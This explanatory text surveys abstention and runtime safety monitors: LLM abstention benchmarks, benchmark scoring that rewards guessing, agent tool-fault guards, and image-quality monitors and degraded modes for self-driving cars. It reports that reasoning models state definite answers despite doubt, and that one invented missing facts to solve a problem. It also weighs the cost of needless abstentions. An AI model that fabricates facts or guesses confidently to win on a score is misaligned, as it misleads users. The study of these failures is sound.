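For brief faults, sending every request twice works better than SilentGuard. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, it had a 60.4% success rate when only the first call was faulty, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

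### Questions that a model should decline

SilentGuard handles bad replies to reasonable questions, but some questions have no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions for *AbstentionBench*. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained, and asking for the missing information counted as abstaining.

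Results for the 20 models varied widely between datasets. Larger models were hardly better, and increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Their written reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer. One made up the missing facts in a mathematics problem and then solved it.

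A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, without causing many more needless abstentions. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on only 88% of a sample.

Later work suggests that models often have the information they need to decide when to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not. Developers could try to read that signal directly. According to *EARS* (2026), a method called LatentRefusal does this for database questions.

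A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to why that answer should be withheld. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that ordinary confidence scores rank correct answers above both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, but barely separate the latter two. A threshold could withhold both, but the scores would give the system little basis for choosing whether to look for more evidence or ask the user to correct the question.

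In tests with medical multiple-choice questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain made most models more uncertain, though this did not always hold for larger models such as GPT-4.1. An engineer who adds this option may therefore need to readjust the confidence threshold.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

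Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores 70 points to the first's 60, despite giving 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t and that each wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t, which is Chow's rule applied to exams. With a target of 0.75, each error loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) The guesser now scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the cautious model still scores 60.

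The mathematics is sound, but it proves only that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. The tests would cause models to guess only if developers trained or selected models for high scores on them, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. *AbstentionBench* provides some supporting evidence from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

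New instructions may also be insufficient. In an experiment described earlier, models kept answering even when the prompt stated a large penalty for errors. They may have to be trained under such penalties before the penalties affect their behaviour.

### Detecting more objects in poor images

Image classifiers can also abstain, but a threshold set in good conditions may stop working in bad ones, as it did for the satellite-image classifiers under heavy cloud.

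Object detection software usually discards any detection below a fixed confidence. If a car's software detects a pedestrian but the confidence is too low, the planning program receives the same list of objects as it would if no pedestrian had been detected.

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, lower this threshold when the image is poor. Their monitor, developed at the German Aerospace Center, calculates 12 simple properties of each image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small network then gives a score L for how common that combination was in the training images. The detection threshold is

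½ + ½ × tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)), with a maximum of 0.7.

The threshold is 0.7 at L = 36, 0.5 at L = 33 and 0.29 at L = 30. A possible pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4 would therefore be left off the list at L = 36 but included at L = 30.

They compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.7 on road images, using two object detectors. Recall is the share of pedestrians found, and precision is the share of detections that were pedestrians, both averaged over images.

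| Object detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

With YOLOv11, recall improved in 377 images and precision fell in only 25, but the detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image.

Part of the gain may come from lowering the threshold, regardless of image quality. A score of 33 is roughly the median for the training images, so the system would use a threshold of 0.5 or lower on about half of them. It would probably also have found more pedestrians with a fixed threshold of 0.5 than with one of 0.7. Comparing the adaptive system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would show what the quality monitor adds.

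The adjustment is continuous, so the car's behaviour does not change suddenly at any single point. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that in a completely corrupted image the system would always detect a pedestrian, and the car would never move. The car needs some other response before the image degrades that far.

### Lower speed and a gap between thresholds

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a car reading speed signs respond to poor images in steps. The car would drive normally while the sign classifier's expected accuracy is above 70%, limit its speed when expected accuracy is between 40% and 70%, and hand over to a person or stop when it is below 40%.

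They estimated the classifier's accuracy under each of 25 combinations of haze and blur, which they added to 4,110 sign images. They then trained a second network to recognize from an image which of the three steps applied. It chose the right step for 92% of test images. This figure is probably optimistic, because versions of the same sign with different amounts of haze could appear in both training and test data. They did not test the steps in a moving car.

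At 30 frames per second, a car that acted on every frame would still choose the wrong step more than twice a second. Vardal and colleagues suggest requiring several high-risk images before issuing a warning. Another standard remedy uses two thresholds, one for entering a degraded mode and a higher one for leaving it.

In the hazy-camera example, the car needed a health score of at least 0.72 to drive safely at 108 km/h. Suppose it slows down when the score falls below 0.72 and speeds up again only when the score rises above 0.82. As the haze comes and goes, the score runs 0.74, 0.71, 0.73, 0.70, 0.75, 0.79, 0.83. With these two thresholds, the car slows down once, at 0.71, and speeds up once, at 0.83, whereas with a single threshold at 0.72 it would change speed four times.

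The gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving degraded mode has to be large compared with the noise in the score. If the true score stays at 0.72 and the readings scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single threshold at 0.72 would make the car change modes on about half of all frames. If the car instead left degraded mode only at 0.82, it would need a reading five standard deviations too high, which happens about once in 32 hours. However, the larger gap sometimes makes the car drive slowly for longer than necessary.

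Slowing down helps because it shortens the stopping distance. In haze with a score of 0.55, the example camera detects a stopped vehicle at 70 m. With the same reaction time and brakes, the highest speed v at which the car can stop in time satisfies

v + v² ÷ 14 = 70,

which gives about 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. A reduction of 18 km/h is therefore enough to make up for a 42% loss of range.

A car can also switch to another sensor or a simpler control program. Ferreira and colleagues describe a design that replaces a learned controller with a simpler, safer one when it detects unsafe behaviour. This is difficult in a car because even a simple controller usually needs the learned model to find pedestrians. A backup radar or laser sensor avoids this problem only if it can detect the relevant objects and isn't affected by the same haze, dirt or damage.

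### Time for a driver to take over

People need time to take over when a system hands them control. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading.

In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers of an obstacle either 5 or 7 seconds in advance. Drivers given the shorter warning reacted faster but made worse decisions.

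These times are longer than a hazy camera allows. At 108 km/h, a car covers about 180 m in 6.1 seconds and 780 m in 26 seconds. The example camera detects a stopped vehicle at 70 m, which the car would reach in 2.3 seconds, so a request for help triggered by that detection would come too late.

The request must therefore come when the view begins to deteriorate. Suppose thickening haze reduces the detection range by 1 m every second, and the car needs 94 m to stop. A warning 6 seconds before the range falls to 94 m has to come at 100 m, and a warning 26 seconds before has to come at 120 m. The range in clear air is also 120 m, so no useful threshold can give the drivers who are slowest to respond enough time at full speed. A car that slows down first can keep driving safely while it waits for the driver, and stop if nobody responds.

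### Whether abstaining moves the harm elsewhere

One objection to all these designs is that they merely shift harm to users who get no answer, reviewers with too much work, or drivers behind a stopped car. The trials measured these harms very unevenly.

| Design | Trigger | Response | Cost when nothing is wrong | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip and colleagues | Failed consistency check | Withholds the result | No loss of correct counts | Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% |
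| Wright and colleagues | A model's reading of the reply | Advises the agent | Not reported | More database questions accomplished |
| Kees and colleagues | Unusual image properties | Keeps less certain detections | Not reported separately | About 5 points fewer pedestrians missed (YOLOv11) |
| Vardal and colleagues | Predicted loss of accuracy | Limits speed, hands over or stops | Some needless restrictions | Not measured |

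Lost service is the easiest cost to estimate. The next table applies SilentGuard's results to 100 tasks, of which a quarter have a fault.

| Harness | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% | 22 | 10 |
| Judge that only advises | 91% | 24.0% | 22 | 9 |
| Auto-repair | 80% | 3.9% | 3 | 20 |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% | 2 | 33 |

SilentGuard prevents 20 wrong answers but leaves 23 more tasks unanswered, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as no answer, which is true of most research and business questions. The case for it is weaker when the answer is a list. On unfamiliar faults, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. A user who can tolerate a few errors in a list might reasonably prefer no guard.

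Overloaded reviewers are a more serious problem, because faults tend to produce many abstentions at once. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day and passes 10% of them to a reviewer, who spends four minutes on each. That takes less than seven hours. If a fault raises the share to 33%, the reviewer has 330 cases and, in an eight-hour day, less than a minute and a half for each. Hurried reviewers make mistakes, so some of the harm that abstaining was meant to prevent still occurs. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, but here the penalty should rise as the queue grows.

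A good harness can reduce this load by identifying which check failed. If 230 of the cases failed for the same reason, an engineer can investigate one broken filter while the reviewer concentrates on the rest. That won't work when the abstentions come from a vague confidence score. False alarms add to the load. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many, as with alarm floods in factories.

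The objection is strongest when stopping is itself unsafe. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway and that a handover is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. Whether a stop is justified depends on how often the alarm is right. In a hypothetical case, stopping in a traffic lane causes a serious crash once in 10,000 stops, and driving on with a badly degraded camera causes one once in 1,000 cases. Stopping is then ten times safer if every alarm is genuine. But if only one alarm in 70 is genuine, as in the earlier example of a well-set alarm for a rare fault, driving on causes a crash about once in 70,000 alarms, and stopping is seven times more dangerous.

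Stopping at every alarm would then do more harm than having no alarm. Slowing from 108 to 90 km/h on a false alarm does far less harm than stopping, so a car can slow down on weak evidence. It can reserve a full stop for alarms that persist or that a second sensor confirms, and pull off the road first if its perception is still good enough.
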